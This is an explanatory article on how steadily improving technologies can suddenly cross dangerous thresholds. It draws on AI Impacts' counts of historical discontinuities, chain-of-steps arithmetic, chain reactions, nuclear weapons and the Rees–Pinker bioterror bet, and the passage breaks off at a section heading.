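# Sudden jumps in technological risk, and why one success can outweigh many failures

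## What is the argument?

Technological risk is the chance that a technology will do serious harm because someone misuses it, makes a mistake with it or loses control of it. People usually judge this risk in advance from the trend in what the technology can do and the record of what has gone wrong so far. They tend to relax if the trend is smooth and the record is clean.

Since about 2000 a number of scientists and philosophers, writing mostly about biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence, have argued that this comfort is partly false. They give two reasons, often in the same breath. A capability that improves steadily can reach a point where a catastrophe becomes possible, so that the danger arrives abruptly although the trend never changed. And once the catastrophe is possible, one success may do the damage, however many attempts failed before it. In steps:

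1. Some capability of a technology improves along a trend.
2. Some serious harm depends on that capability passing a threshold, meaning a level below which the harm is nearly impossible and above which it becomes likely.
3. Past the threshold there will be repeated attempts. An attempt is any one occasion on which the harm could occur, whether by attack, error or accident.
4. One success is enough to cause the loss, and the loss may be irreversible: nobody can recover from it, or learn from the mistake and do better next time.

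It follows that a smooth trend and a clean record are weaker evidence of safety than they seem.

These steps don't show that a catastrophe is probable, or even that a given technology has a threshold. Those are factual questions, and the answers differ from case to case. The steps also leave out whether the attempts are independent, which matters a good deal in practice. Correlated attempts tend to succeed or fail together because they share a cause. If a thousand would-be poisoners all lack the same ingredient, their failures show little more than one failure would, and if the ingredient goes on sale, they may all succeed in the same month.

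Capability, hazard and risk are easy to confuse. In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), an article co-written with the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker, the astronomer Martin Rees recalls that in 2018 a team in Edmonton, Canada, reported synthesising the extinct horsepox virus. The capability is building a poxvirus from scratch. The hazard is the harm this could do, which here is the return of smallpox, since the result implied that someone could build that virus too. The risk is the probability that somebody releases it, combined with the size of the epidemic that would follow. The Edmonton report was firm evidence about the capability but much weaker evidence about the risk, which also depends on whether anyone with the skill wants to bring smallpox back.

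Probability here means the best estimate people can make at the time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), gives the example of the first atomic explosion, which some people worried might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but in Bostrom's view the risk was real because the people deciding did not know that.

Bostrom also distinguishes losses a population can endure from terminal ones, and he does so at every scale. Death or severe brain injury is terminal for a person, and genocide is terminal for a people. A loss can therefore be irreversible without ending humanity, so someone who thinks human extinction is far-fetched can still apply the argument to a city.

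### What people mean by a discontinuity

Much of the dispute about sudden danger comes from the word "discontinuity," which can mean a step above the trend, a change in the rate of progress, or merely fast progress.

The research group AI Impacts gives a way to measure jumps above a trend in its page *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with the full range of human abilities). The page defines a discontinuity as an advance that lifts some measure substantially above the level one would expect if it had kept improving at its past rate. The size of the jump is the number of years the same advance would have taken at that rate. By this standard, computer chess made a jump of a bit over five years in 2007.

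The arithmetic is simple. In an example from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units is worth 100 years at the old rate. Five years have really passed, so the jump is 95 years:

(800 − 600) / 2 − 5 = 95

Because the elapsed time is subtracted, a technology that stands still for a century and then makes all of that century's expected progress at once has not jumped, since it is back where extrapolation put it.

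The result depends on which curve the researcher fits, and AI Impacts openly uses judgment in choosing one. Suppose a measure reads 100, 200, 400 and 800 in successive years. A researcher who fits a doubling curve to the first three readings finds the fourth exactly on trend. One who draws a straight line from the first reading to the third gets a rate of 150 units a year, so the final rise of 400 units counts as more than two and a half years of progress in one. Fast but continuous progress, with no single step far above its own curve, therefore looks like a jump to someone who fits a straight line.

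A change in rate falls somewhere between the other two meanings. When a measure has been flat for decades and then rises steeply, the first readings after the turn are far above the old trend. If the rise continues, it becomes the new trend. As a rule of thumb, AI Impacts keeps expecting the old rate after one jump, but after two in a row it starts a new trend from the third point. So the same development can count as a jump in the year it happens and as ordinary progress ten years later.

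*Continuity Assumptions*, an essay on disagreements about AI safety, uses a picture of two cliffs to distinguish a true step, which goes from low to high with nothing in between, from a curve that only becomes very steep. The two look alike from far enough away. The best-known example of the steep curve, still hypothetical, is AI systems helping to build better AI systems, with each round a little quicker than the last. AI Impacts notes that this would not strictly be a discontinuity, though it could feel much like one to the people living through it. Whether AI progress has been or will be of this kind is a separate dispute.

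The four steps of the argument require only that a capability cross a threshold, not that there be a discontinuity in the strict sense. A steep curve, a change of rate or a step can each take it across, but they give people different amounts of warning. If the curve is steep but regular, someone who knows the curve and the threshold can calculate the date of the crossing. After an unnoticed change of rate, the same calculation gives a date that is too late. With a true step, the calculation can't predict the date at all. In practice, often nobody knows where the threshold is, and then even a perfectly regular trend gives little warning.

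AI Impacts leaves out of its count any jump from zero to a measure's first positive value, such as the number of Xootr scooters in the world on the first day of production. Such a jump amounts to infinitely many years of past progress. The group treats these cases separately because every measure that begins at zero has one. The first catastrophe of a particular kind is also a move from zero to one, so a finding that technologies rarely jump does not by itself show that new kinds of disaster rarely arrive without warning. The group answers a similar point about useful inventions by saying that anything important usually falls under some broader measure that already has a history. An engineered plague would be the first of its kind, but its deaths would also count as deaths from epidemics, which have a long record for comparison.

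### Capability, use and harm

Even when people agree on what a jump is, they may be measuring different things. The cotton gin, a machine that removes the seeds from cotton, can be measured in three ways, all taken from a list that AI Impacts drew up for another purpose. The amount of cotton a gin can clean per minute in perfect laboratory conditions measures capability, the amount its owners actually clean per day measures use, and the number of workers it injures measures harm. A much better gin that never left the laboratory would raise the first figure without changing the other two.

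Use also jumps on its own all the time. One example from the same page is deliveries of seltzer water to one researcher's street, which rose sharply when her household found out which grocery shop sold it cheapest. Methods of making and delivering seltzer had not improved, and the increase harmed nobody.

Harm is the most important case. The argument is that harm from a dangerous technology can jump suddenly even while the technology's capability grows smoothly. For example, the lorries crossing an old bridge might get slightly heavier every year, and the traffic might grow steadily, until one day a lorry much like the previous day's brings the bridge down. A chart of lorry weights would show nothing unusual for that day. A forecaster who has shown that a capability will grow smoothly has therefore not yet shown anything about the harm.

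The argument makes two claims, that danger can rise suddenly and that one success can outweigh many failures, and either can hold without the other. The chess jump of 2007 was a real step above the trend, but no catastrophe followed. Nuclear weapons after their invention are an example of the reverse. Bostrom wrote that large arsenals on hair-trigger alert inevitably carry a significant risk of accidental war. Every false alarm or tense week is then another attempt, meaning an occasion on which the harm could occur, and the danger persists from year to year even if nobody improves the warheads.

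An objection to one half of the argument therefore does not answer the whole. Good evidence that technologies seldom jump would give no reason to think a hair-trigger arsenal is any safer. Likewise, even if the police catch nearly every would-be attacker, some capability could still be about to cross a threshold.

### Where the argument came from

Most parts of the argument were in print by April 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published the essay *Why the future doesn't need us* in *Wired*. Joy (2000) argued that in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, a series of small advances, each sensible in itself, adds up to great power and so to great danger. In the twentieth century, a nuclear weapon needed rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes tended to need large facilities. The new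 technologies, he thought, would need only knowledge, which would put what he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" within reach of individuals and small groups. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a self-replicating machine or organism can become many, so a single release might be enough to cause a disaster.

Joy also recorded an early version of the opposite view. When he took his worries to Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers, Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Hillis was talking about humans merging with robots, and he may well be right about that. His answer is less comforting when a danger has a threshold, because people get used to the trend leading up to the threshold but have no practice with what comes after it.

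Bostrom argued in 2002 that people cannot learn to manage existential risks by trial and error. Human habits for dealing with danger, he observed, grew out of disasters that happened many times, such as epidemics, wars, industrial accidents and earthquakes. People saw what went wrong, limited the damage and did better. He defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential, which leaves "no opportunity to learn from errors". Managing such a risk therefore takes foresight and a willingness to act and bear the costs before anything has happened. He later broadened this idea into the vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that continued invention will at some point make the devastation of civilisation very likely unless the world changes how it governs itself.

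The claim is hard to dispute, but it covers only the final catastrophe. Bostrom concedes in a footnote that people can learn from milder versions of some of these dangers, as small meteor strikes help scientists estimate the odds of a large one. He thought that most of the serious existential risks have no such precedent, which seems too strong for engineered disease. The escape of foot-and-mouth virus from the Pirbright laboratory in Surrey in 2007, which Rees and Pinker mention, was not an existential catastrophe, but it taught people something about how laboratories leak.

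Rees did most to make the idea familiar. In an article for the launch of his 2003 book *Our Final Century*, he imagined "millions of independent fingers on the button of a doomsday machine", where one person's irrational act or error would kill everyone. Physics Today's *Is humanity on the eve of destruction?* (2006) reported a lecture three years later in which he said that "in a global village there will be global village idiots", and that just one could be too many.

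In the 2003 article, Rees doubted that the world could ever reach the point where millions of people each had a finger on the button of a doomsday machine, just as nobody can build a very high house of cards. He expected that long before then, millions of people would be able to cause events on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks of the day, and that the fear of repeated attacks that nobody could prevent might wear society down. This forecast is also grim, but it differs from a single fatal success because society would have had warnings.

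According to The Independent's review of the book, Rees also bet $1,000 that a release of engineered pathogens would kill a million people by 2020. Pinker took up the wager in 2017 for $400. Under the terms on the Long Bets website, Rees would win if one case of "bioterror or bioerror" caused a million casualties within six months, provided that those six months began before the end of 2020.

In their joint article, Pinker argues against Rees from base rates, meaning how often something has happened in comparable past cases. When an extreme and specific kind of event has never occurred, he argues, the odds are against it. He adds that few people want senseless destruction, and that only a fraction of those have the knowledge, intelligence and discipline to engineer a superbug. This challenges the premise about repeated attempts, and it is also a fair reply to Joy, who wrote as if knowledge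 were all that an attacker needed. Rees does not claim that such people are common, but he answers that "even one feat is too many" if the damage spreads around the world. Both accept that the harm is heavy-tailed, meaning that the few largest events account for much of the total damage. A low frequency of attacks therefore does not settle the size of the risk, and what they disagree about is how low the frequency is.

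The bet has not helped to settle the disagreement. Covid-19 passed the casualty threshold many times over, but the terms exclude natural pandemics. When the bet fell due in January 2021, Pinker and Rees agreed to wait for better evidence on where the virus came from. By June 2021 they thought they might never be able to settle the bet. A World Health Organization advisory group reported in June 2025, and 23 of its 27 original members have since written, in an article in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins*, that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin. That favours Pinker, but a win for him would mean eighteen years without a success, and part of their disagreement is over how much such a record proves.

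## How can a steady trend produce a sudden jump?

An old bridge can collapse under one more lorry when only one quantity has been growing, but most jumps involve more than that. Two steady trends may interact, many small chances may multiply, or a process may begin to accelerate itself. These mechanisms are worth distinguishing because someone watching the underlying trends can see some of them coming years ahead and others hardly at all.

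### A barrier on a second measure

The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, or 26 knots. By 1909, the fastest ocean liners averaged about the same speed across the Atlantic. Katja Grace (2020), a researcher at AI Impacts, points out that if the Wright Flyer could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But the first aeroplanes flew a few hundred feet, and a non-stop crossing requires a range of around 1,600 miles.

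For sixteen years aeroplanes gained speed and range while ships kept setting all the Atlantic records. Then in June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified Vickers Vimy bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours, averaging 106 knots, roughly four times the liners' record. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* counts this as a jump equal to 351 years of progress at the previous rate.

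Aircraft went from 26 knots to 106 in sixteen years, an average gain of five knots a year, and no single year need have been unusual. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds only one jump of more than ten years' progress between 1903 and 1976, in 1956, so aircraft speed did not jump in 1919. The Atlantic record jumped that year because aircraft could finally fly far enough to cross the ocean, which added sixteen years of gains in speed to the record at once. The jump was large partly because ships had been improving slowly. The extra 80 knots equalled some 350 years of progress on a straight-line trend, so ships must have been gaining less than a quarter of a knot a year.

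AI Impacts took these records from online sources and did not verify them. It thinks the steamship records are fairly complete, because liners competed for an unofficial speed title, the Blue Riband. One or two missing records could change the 351-year figure, but they could hardly explain a fourfold gap.

The first intercontinental missile is a stricter case, because the laws of motion tie a missile's range to its speed. Until the late 1950s, the fastest way to send a weapon across the Atlantic was in a piloted aircraft, so weapons and passengers shared a speed record, which was 288 knots in 1945. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the R-7 missile, which probably averaged about 10,000 knots. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* puts the jump at around 500 years of progress at the previous rate.

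An aeroplane can cross an ocean slowly, but a ballistic missile can't. It has no power for most of its flight and travels like a thrown stone. If one ignores air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a projectile goes farthest when it leaves at 45 degrees, and then

range = v² / g

where v is the launch speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. To cover 1,600 miles, a missile has to leave at about five kilometres a second, or nearly 10,000 knots. Some of that speed goes into climbing. The horizontal part is about 7,000 knots, which is the figure Grace gives for the shortest Atlantic crossing. AI Impacts also runs the calculation the other way. For the jump to be smaller than a century, the missile would have needed a horizontal speed below 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would have come down within 300 kilometres. So long as aircraft flew at a few hundred knots, the first missile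 to cross the ocean had to break the record by a wide margin.

Grace thinks a forecaster could plausibly have predicted the missile jump. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds, and a forecaster could have worked out what would happen when rockets became fast enough for intercontinental range. The size of the jump was easier to predict than the date, because physics set a minimum size while the date depended on a secret Soviet programme. In 1919 people clearly expected the flight. The *Daily Mail* had offered a large cash prize before the war put the contest on hold, and several teams were preparing as soon as peace returned.

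In both cases, the forecaster needs to know that the second measure matters and how much of it is enough. A chart of Atlantic speed records up to 1918 includes only ships' records, so extending it more carefully would not have helped to predict the jump.

### Chains in which every step must succeed

Many projects, including harmful ones, succeed only if every step succeeds. If the steps are independent and each has probability p of success, the chance of completing a project with n steps is pⁿ.

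| Success at each step | Chance of completing 20 steps | Longest chain with at least an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 3 steps |
| 90% | 12% | 6 steps |
| 95% | 36% | 13 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 68 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 692 steps |

Suppose the chance of success at each step starts at 80 percent and rises by one percentage point a year. Over the first ten years, the chance of completing a 20-step project rises from 1 percent to 12 percent. Over the next nine, it rises from 12 percent to 82 percent. Someone who recorded only whether projects were completed would see a decade of almost constant failure and then a shift to mostly successes, although the steps improved at the same pace throughout. Strictly, this is a steep curve and not a jump. The curve gets steeper as the number of steps grows. With 100 steps, the chance of completing the project is less than 1 percent if each step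 succeeds 95 percent of the time, and 37 percent if each succeeds 99 percent of the time.

The last column of the table follows a rule noted in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026): the length of task a system can complete at a fixed rate of success grows roughly in proportion to the inverse of its error rate per step, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same arithmetic to argue that tests made up of short tasks can mislead people about language models. Improving a model's accuracy from 98 to 99 percent per step looks negligible on a short test, but it lengthens the chain the model can complete half the time from 34 steps to 68.

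This arithmetic makes two assumptions that often fail. The first is that the steps are independent. Suppose instead that one attempt in ten begins with a fault that ruins every step, and the other nine have no faults. Each step still succeeds 90 percent of the time, but the whole 20-step chain also succeeds 90 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent if the steps were independent. The second assumption, which *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* states explicitly, is that nobody corrects a mistake. Learning to check one's work can matter more than years of getting better at the work itself. If someone can notice a failed step and try it once more, the success rate per step rises from 80 percent to 96 percent, and the success rate for the 20-step chain rises from 1 percent to 44 percent.

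Results from current AI systems fit the general pattern but not the exact formula. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests how well AI models write code for working three-dimensional scenes. On one of its tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high on 13-step sequences as on short ones. The same model's score fell much less when it worked through OpenAI's coding tool, Codex CLI. The score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 dropped sharply at around five steps, which a constant error rate would not produce.

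Forecasters can calculate the rise well in advance if they can measure success at each step, and recording how far each failed attempt got helps them do this. Completed projects alone aren't enough, because for years there are almost none.

### One missing ability

Sometimes a system can do everything a task requires except one thing. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and the system succeeds 99 percent of the time on 19 of them but always fails the other. It never completes the task. If its success rate on that step also reaches 99 percent, it completes the whole task about 82 percent of the time.

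*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* makes this argument about AI. The article is from the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that artificial superintelligence would kill everyone. It suggests that there may be a dozen candidates for the "missing piece", including long-term memory, and that an AI could improve abruptly once a laboratory supplies the last one. It also concedes that nobody knows what the piece is or how close anyone is to it.

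The arithmetic alone does not show that the total success rate will jump suddenly. With the other 19 steps fixed at 99 percent, the total is always about 83 percent of the weak step's success rate. When the weak step succeeds 10 percent of the time, the total is 8 percent, and when it succeeds half the time, the total is 41 percent. The total can therefore rise only as abruptly as the missing ability improves. If that ability improves slowly, so does the total, and predicting a sudden jump requires a further reason to think the ability will arrive all at once.

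Farm tractors are a real example of a missing ability. According to White, in *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*, the small tractors of the late 1910s were excellent at ploughing and could pull mowers and reapers. But they were too heavy and low, with big steel wheels, to cultivate a field of growing maize or cotton. Ploughing took so much power that many farmers kept one or two extra horses for it, and a tractor could replace only those horses. In 1925 International Harvester began selling the Farmall widely. It was a lighter tractor with high clearance that could cultivate as well as plough. By White's account, the wholesale replacement of the horse started in earnest after that.

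AI Impacts answers the missing-ability argument well by pointing out that people can usually supply the missing ability themselves. Self-driving cars will not suddenly improve navigation, for example, because human drivers already navigate by computer. The same reply applies to early tractors, since farmers ploughed with the tractor and cultivated with the horse. The group allows an exception where computers are quick but can't drive safely, because a human driver can't use the computer's speed.

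Anyone who can name the missing ability can forecast this kind of jump by watching that ability improve, as any maize farmer could have done with tractors. *If Anyone Builds It* says that nobody can name the missing ability for AI. If that is right, nobody can forecast the jump, but there is also little evidence that one is coming.

### Processes that sustain themselves

Some events cause more events of the same kind. Let R be the average number of further events that each one causes. A single event then leads on average to R more, these lead to R² more, and so on. When R is below one, the expected total is

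1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

The total number of events is 2 when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9, 100 when R is 0.99, and 1,000 when R is 0.999. It has no finite limit when R is 1 or more. The same increase of 0.1 in R therefore adds half an event when R starts at 0.5, but makes the total unlimited when R starts at 0.9.

In a nuclear chain reaction, R is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three more neutrons. Some of those split other nuclei, and others escape through the surface of the metal. A bigger lump has less surface for its volume, so a smaller share of the neutrons escape, and R rises smoothly as the lump grows. The critical mass is the amount of uranium at which R reaches one. It depends on factors such as shape, since a thin sheet loses more neutrons than a ball. *If Anyone Builds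 It* stresses that nothing new happens to the individual neutrons at this point. Adding a little more uranium takes R from just below one to just above it, and a reaction that would have died out now grows.

In an epidemic the events are infections, and epidemiologists call R the reproduction number. Take a disease in which each patient would infect three others if nobody were immune. If 70 percent of people are immune, R is 3 × 0.3, or 0.9, and a traveller who brings the disease to a city starts an outbreak of ten cases on average, counting the traveller. If immunity falls five points, to 65 percent, R is 1.05. An outbreak that takes hold then grows until enough people have recovered and become immune to push R back below one. In the simplest textbook model, where everyone mixes at random, it infects about 33,000 people in a city of a million.

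Even so, in the same model a single infected traveller has only about a one-in-eleven chance of starting the large outbreak, because the first few patients may happen to infect nobody. A city could therefore pass the threshold and receive several infected travellers without a large outbreak, and its record would look the same as before.

These processes give warning before they reach the threshold. One divided by the average total equals 1 − R, so R is 0.8 if the average outbreak has five cases and 0.95 if it has twenty. Because 1 − R falls in a straight line to zero as R approaches one, someone adding uranium piece by piece, or counting the cases that follow each imported infection, can estimate how near the threshold is without crossing it. The estimate is less reliable for infections than for uranium. Outbreaks near the threshold vary enormously in size, so the average of a handful is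 a poor guide, and R can change abruptly if a virus mutates or people change their habits.

How much time people have to respond after R passes 1 depends on how long each round takes. At R = 1.1, numbers double about every seven rounds. If a disease takes five days to pass from one person to the next, doubling takes about five weeks, which is long enough to close schools. In a lump of bomb metal, a round takes around a hundred-millionth of a second, so nobody can intervene once the reaction starts.

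*If Anyone Builds It* lists AI systems that build better AI systems as a possible loop of this kind. AI Impacts replies in general terms that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast enough and far enough to dominate everything else, so anyone who argues that one will has to give a value for something like R.

### One trend overtaking another

When a fast-improving method overtakes a slower-improving one, the record starts to rise faster but doesn't jump. In Grace's example, if rockets start out below other projectiles but improve faster, the altitude record climbs more steeply once rockets take the lead. The Atlantic speed record did jump, because aeroplanes lacked the range to make the crossing until they were already much faster than ships.

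People's choices can change suddenly even when a technology improves steadily. Suppose a new machine costs twice as much as the old one and gets 5 percent cheaper every year. After 13 years it still costs about 3 percent more, and after 14 it costs about 2 percent less. If all buyers faced the same prices and cared about nothing else, the new machine's share of sales would go from zero to 100 percent in that one year, even though its price fell by the same 5 percent as in every other year.

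In *Horses*, a short talk from 2025, Andy Jones, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, argues that engines improved steadily but became equivalent to horses suddenly. He says engines improved by about 20 percent a decade for two centuries, and then 90 percent of the horses in the United States disappeared between 1930 and 1950.

American farms took four decades to lose 90 percent of their horses and mules, twice as long as Jones allows. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) reports that the number peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and did not fall below 3 million until about 1960. Animal pulling power fell by about 53 percent between 1930 and 1950. Tractors provided 11 percent of the power on farms in 1920, 40 percent in 1930, 65 percent in 1940 and 88 percent in 1950. In 1954 there were still about 4.1 million horses and mules alongside 4.69 million tractors, according to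 census figures in Southeast AgNet (2026), a farm news service.

Part of the reason is that horses became cheaper. By 1925 the real price of a grown horse was less than half what it had been in 1915. Tractors also made feed cheaper by raising farm output, which lowered crop prices. Olmstead and Rhode think this explains why so many studies found little difference in cost between horses and tractors. A farmer who already owned a healthy horse had little reason to get rid of it.

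Jones's "sudden" better describes the breeders, who had to think about what a foal would be worth years later. By the mid-1920s, the number of licensed stallions and jacks (male donkeys) in six important breeding states had typically fallen to less than a third of its level ten years earlier. Horses by then made up only about 15 to 30 percent of investment in new farm power, although they still supplied most of the power in use. The change was therefore predictable, and people did predict it. In 1931 the Department of Agriculture noted that breeders were producing only half the colts needed to maintain the herd.

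Jones's other example is chess, where the gap between two players' Elo ratings gives their expected scores. He says that computers gained about 50 points a year, and that in ten years grandmasters went from winning 90 percent of their games against a computer to losing 90 percent. These figures don't quite fit together. If computers gained 500 points in ten years, a grandmaster's expected score could fall from about 81 percent to 19 percent, but a fall from 90 to 10 would take about fifteen years. That is still a very fast reversal for such a steady trend.

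To forecast that one trend will overtake another, a forecaster has to be right about both. An analyst writing for ChessBase, a chess news site, overestimated how long humans could keep up with computers. He wrote that top grandmasters had been about 300 points stronger than the best computers a decade earlier, and that the twenty best humans were now drawing their matches against them. He saw no evidence that computers were about to take over, because the leading humans seemed to be improving just as fast. Scores had indeed been level for a few years.

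A jump can also occur when a steadily growing threat overtakes a fixed defence. If a fortress has walls three metres thick and the enemy's shells penetrate ten centimetres deeper every year, shells that reach 2.9 metres leave everyone inside unhurt. Two years later the shells can penetrate 3.1 metres, so an improvement of about 7 percent has removed all the garrison's protection. This is about the easiest kind of jump to forecast, provided that the defenders know how thick their walls are and can measure how deep the enemy's shells go. They can then thicken the walls, which may prevent the jump.

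### Why the change is often smoother

Technologies don't seem to jump as often as these simple mechanisms might suggest. The usual explanation is that cruder versions nearly always come first and people put them to partial use, so most of the effect arrives before the threshold.

AI Impacts adds an economic reason. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres a second. Gunmakers who knew this would find it worth spending nearly a hundred times as much to build such a gun. The first ones would be far better but also far more expensive, so bullet speed would jump without a great jump in value for money. The group presents this as theory and is unsure how well the evidence supports it. The atomic bomb is one case in its favour. It delivered enormously more explosive power for its weight, but Grace's uncertain estimates don't clearly show that it made explosive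 power cheaper.

Atlantic travel fits the explanation too. The speed record jumped with Alcock and Brown's flight in 1919, but scheduled aeroplane and seaplane services only began in the mid-1930s, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes*. Pressurised airliners followed in 1945, taking about 11 hours with stops in Newfoundland and Ireland. AirlineRatings' *How The Jet Airliner Eclipsed Ocean Liners* dates the damage to passenger shipping to the jets of 1958 and after, so shipping companies had almost forty years to prepare. Similarly, about four-fifths of American farms with a tractor in 1940 still kept horses or mules.

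So the objection is strong for use and for economic value. It is weaker for harm, for three reasons.

Gunmakers smooth the jump in value because they know the threshold is there and pay to reach it. Accidents lack this smoothing because nobody works towards them. An attacker may well work towards a harmful threshold, but the extra effort then leads to crossing it earlier than the old trend implied.

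Precursors also have to be visible to serve as a warning. The rockets that hit London in 1944 could never have crossed the Atlantic, but no general could overlook them. An attempt that fails at the nineteenth of twenty steps, however, may leave no more trace than one that fails at the first.

Finally, much of the smoothness in the historical curves comes from averaging. Replacing the last team of horses with a tractor was an abrupt change for a farm, but farms differed in size, soil and crops, so millions of farmers made the change at different times and the national curve stayed smooth. In 1940, tractors supplied 79 percent of farm power in the Pacific states but only 31 percent in the band from Kentucky down to Alabama and Mississippi, according to Olmstead and Rhode. When crossing a threshold once is enough to cause the harm, as when a flood tops a city's only sea wall, there is no averaging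 to smooth the jump.

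## How often have technologies jumped in the past?

Several researchers have tried to count past jumps in technology to check the claim that progress is mostly smooth. Most of the debate starts from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of cases that the group extended until 2020. The aim was to find a base rate, which gives a starting point for estimating how likely a technology is to jump.

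### How AI Impacts counted

AI Impacts (2019) collected about ninety suggestions of changes that might have been abrupt, many of them through questions on Facebook and Quora. The researchers then looked for a way to measure each change. For Eli Whitney's cotton gin, for example, they used pounds of cotton ginned per person per day. They set many suggestions aside for lack of data and ended up with 38 trends in 21 areas.

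At each data point, they measured the jump in years of past progress, using the calculation that gives 95 years for the measure that rose from 600 to 800. They recorded every jump of at least ten years and called a jump large if it was at least a century. They called a jump robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to lie plainly outside it. This judgment is subjective, but it's needed because a point in a sparse or noisy record can easily land a century ahead of the best guess by luck.

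They found 88 jumps in 20 of the 38 trends. Of the 88 jumps, 39 were large, and 14 were both large and robust. Those 14 came from only ten events, since one event can raise several measures at once.

| Event | What jumped | Years of past progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
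| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | At least 100 |
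| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7, a ceramic, 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

Four of the ten events are Atlantic crossings, where a new method could not set any record until it could span the ocean. Of the 88 jumps, 73 came from 16 trends in what AI Impacts calls product features, which are qualities people want but not the whole point of the product, such as the size of ships or the height of buildings. In the six trends that came closer to measuring what a product is for, the researchers found two jumps, neither large. One rich or determined person can pay for an enormous ship, but it is much harder to buy a sudden improvement in how well ships do their job.

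The average trend had only a 0.1 percent chance per year of a large, robust jump, but such jumps supplied about 14 percent of all the progress in an average trend. The second figure is more useful for thinking about thresholds. If a dangerous threshold lies at an unknown point along a trend like these, there is roughly a one in seven chance that a century-sized jump will carry the technology across it.

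The researchers chose trends that somebody already suspected of containing a jump, so AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. The true rate could be higher, because the researchers followed some trends for only a short period and may have missed jumps outside it.

Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in rate, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Before the ceramic superconductors of the late 1980s, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 0.41 degrees a year, and afterwards it rose by 5.7. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, anyone who has just seen a jump should expect progress to stay fast rather than return to the old rate.

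### Nuclear weapons

The atomic bomb is the clearest case in the collection. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares explosives by how many kilograms of TNT would match one kilogram of each. This figure rose from around 0.5 to around 2 over about a thousand years, then jumped to about 4,500 with the first nuclear weapons.

A rise from 0.5 to 2 is two doublings, or one every five centuries. A rise from 2 to 4,500 is about eleven more, which would have taken between five and six thousand years at the old pace. AI Impacts, working from the individual explosives and their dates, calculates about seven thousand. The jump still exceeds three thousand years if the earlier trend is fitted with a straight line, or with an exponential that leaves out early gunpowder. The jump also started a new trend. Grace (2015) reports in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*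 that by 1960 the best weapons were 5 million times as powerful as TNT.

The jump in power per weight reflects the huge gap between the energy in chemical bonds and the energy in atomic nuclei. The critical mass doesn't explain that jump, but it does explain why a lump of uranium goes so quickly from inert to explosive. Money probably mattered too. Physicists mostly came to believe a bomb was possible from about 1939, and within a few years the United States had spent $23 billion on it in 2018 money. The prospect of the jump may have attracted that spending. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* points out that there is little reason to spend a small sum every year on a project that plainly needs a vast one.

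A forecaster who extrapolated the trend in explosive power in 1938 would have predicted the atomic bomb thousands of years too late. Physicists who knew about fission in 1939 had about six years' notice.

Nuclear weapons brought no clear jump in the price of explosive power. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, and enough ammonium nitrate to match a ton of TNT cost about $5,600. Building one more Nagasaki-type bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 if the cost of the Manhattan Project is spread over the nine bombs made by then. These estimates are rough, and the figures for conventional bombs are too low because they cover only the explosive filling. An American plan reported in 2013 works out at about $400 a ton, so nuclear explosives apparently did become cheap eventually.

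AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because people search hard for small improvements in them. This is plausible for measures that matter to buyers, such as cost-effectiveness. But for people in a city under attack, the important change was that one aeroplane could now carry the explosive power of thousands of ordinary bombs.

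### The Great Eastern

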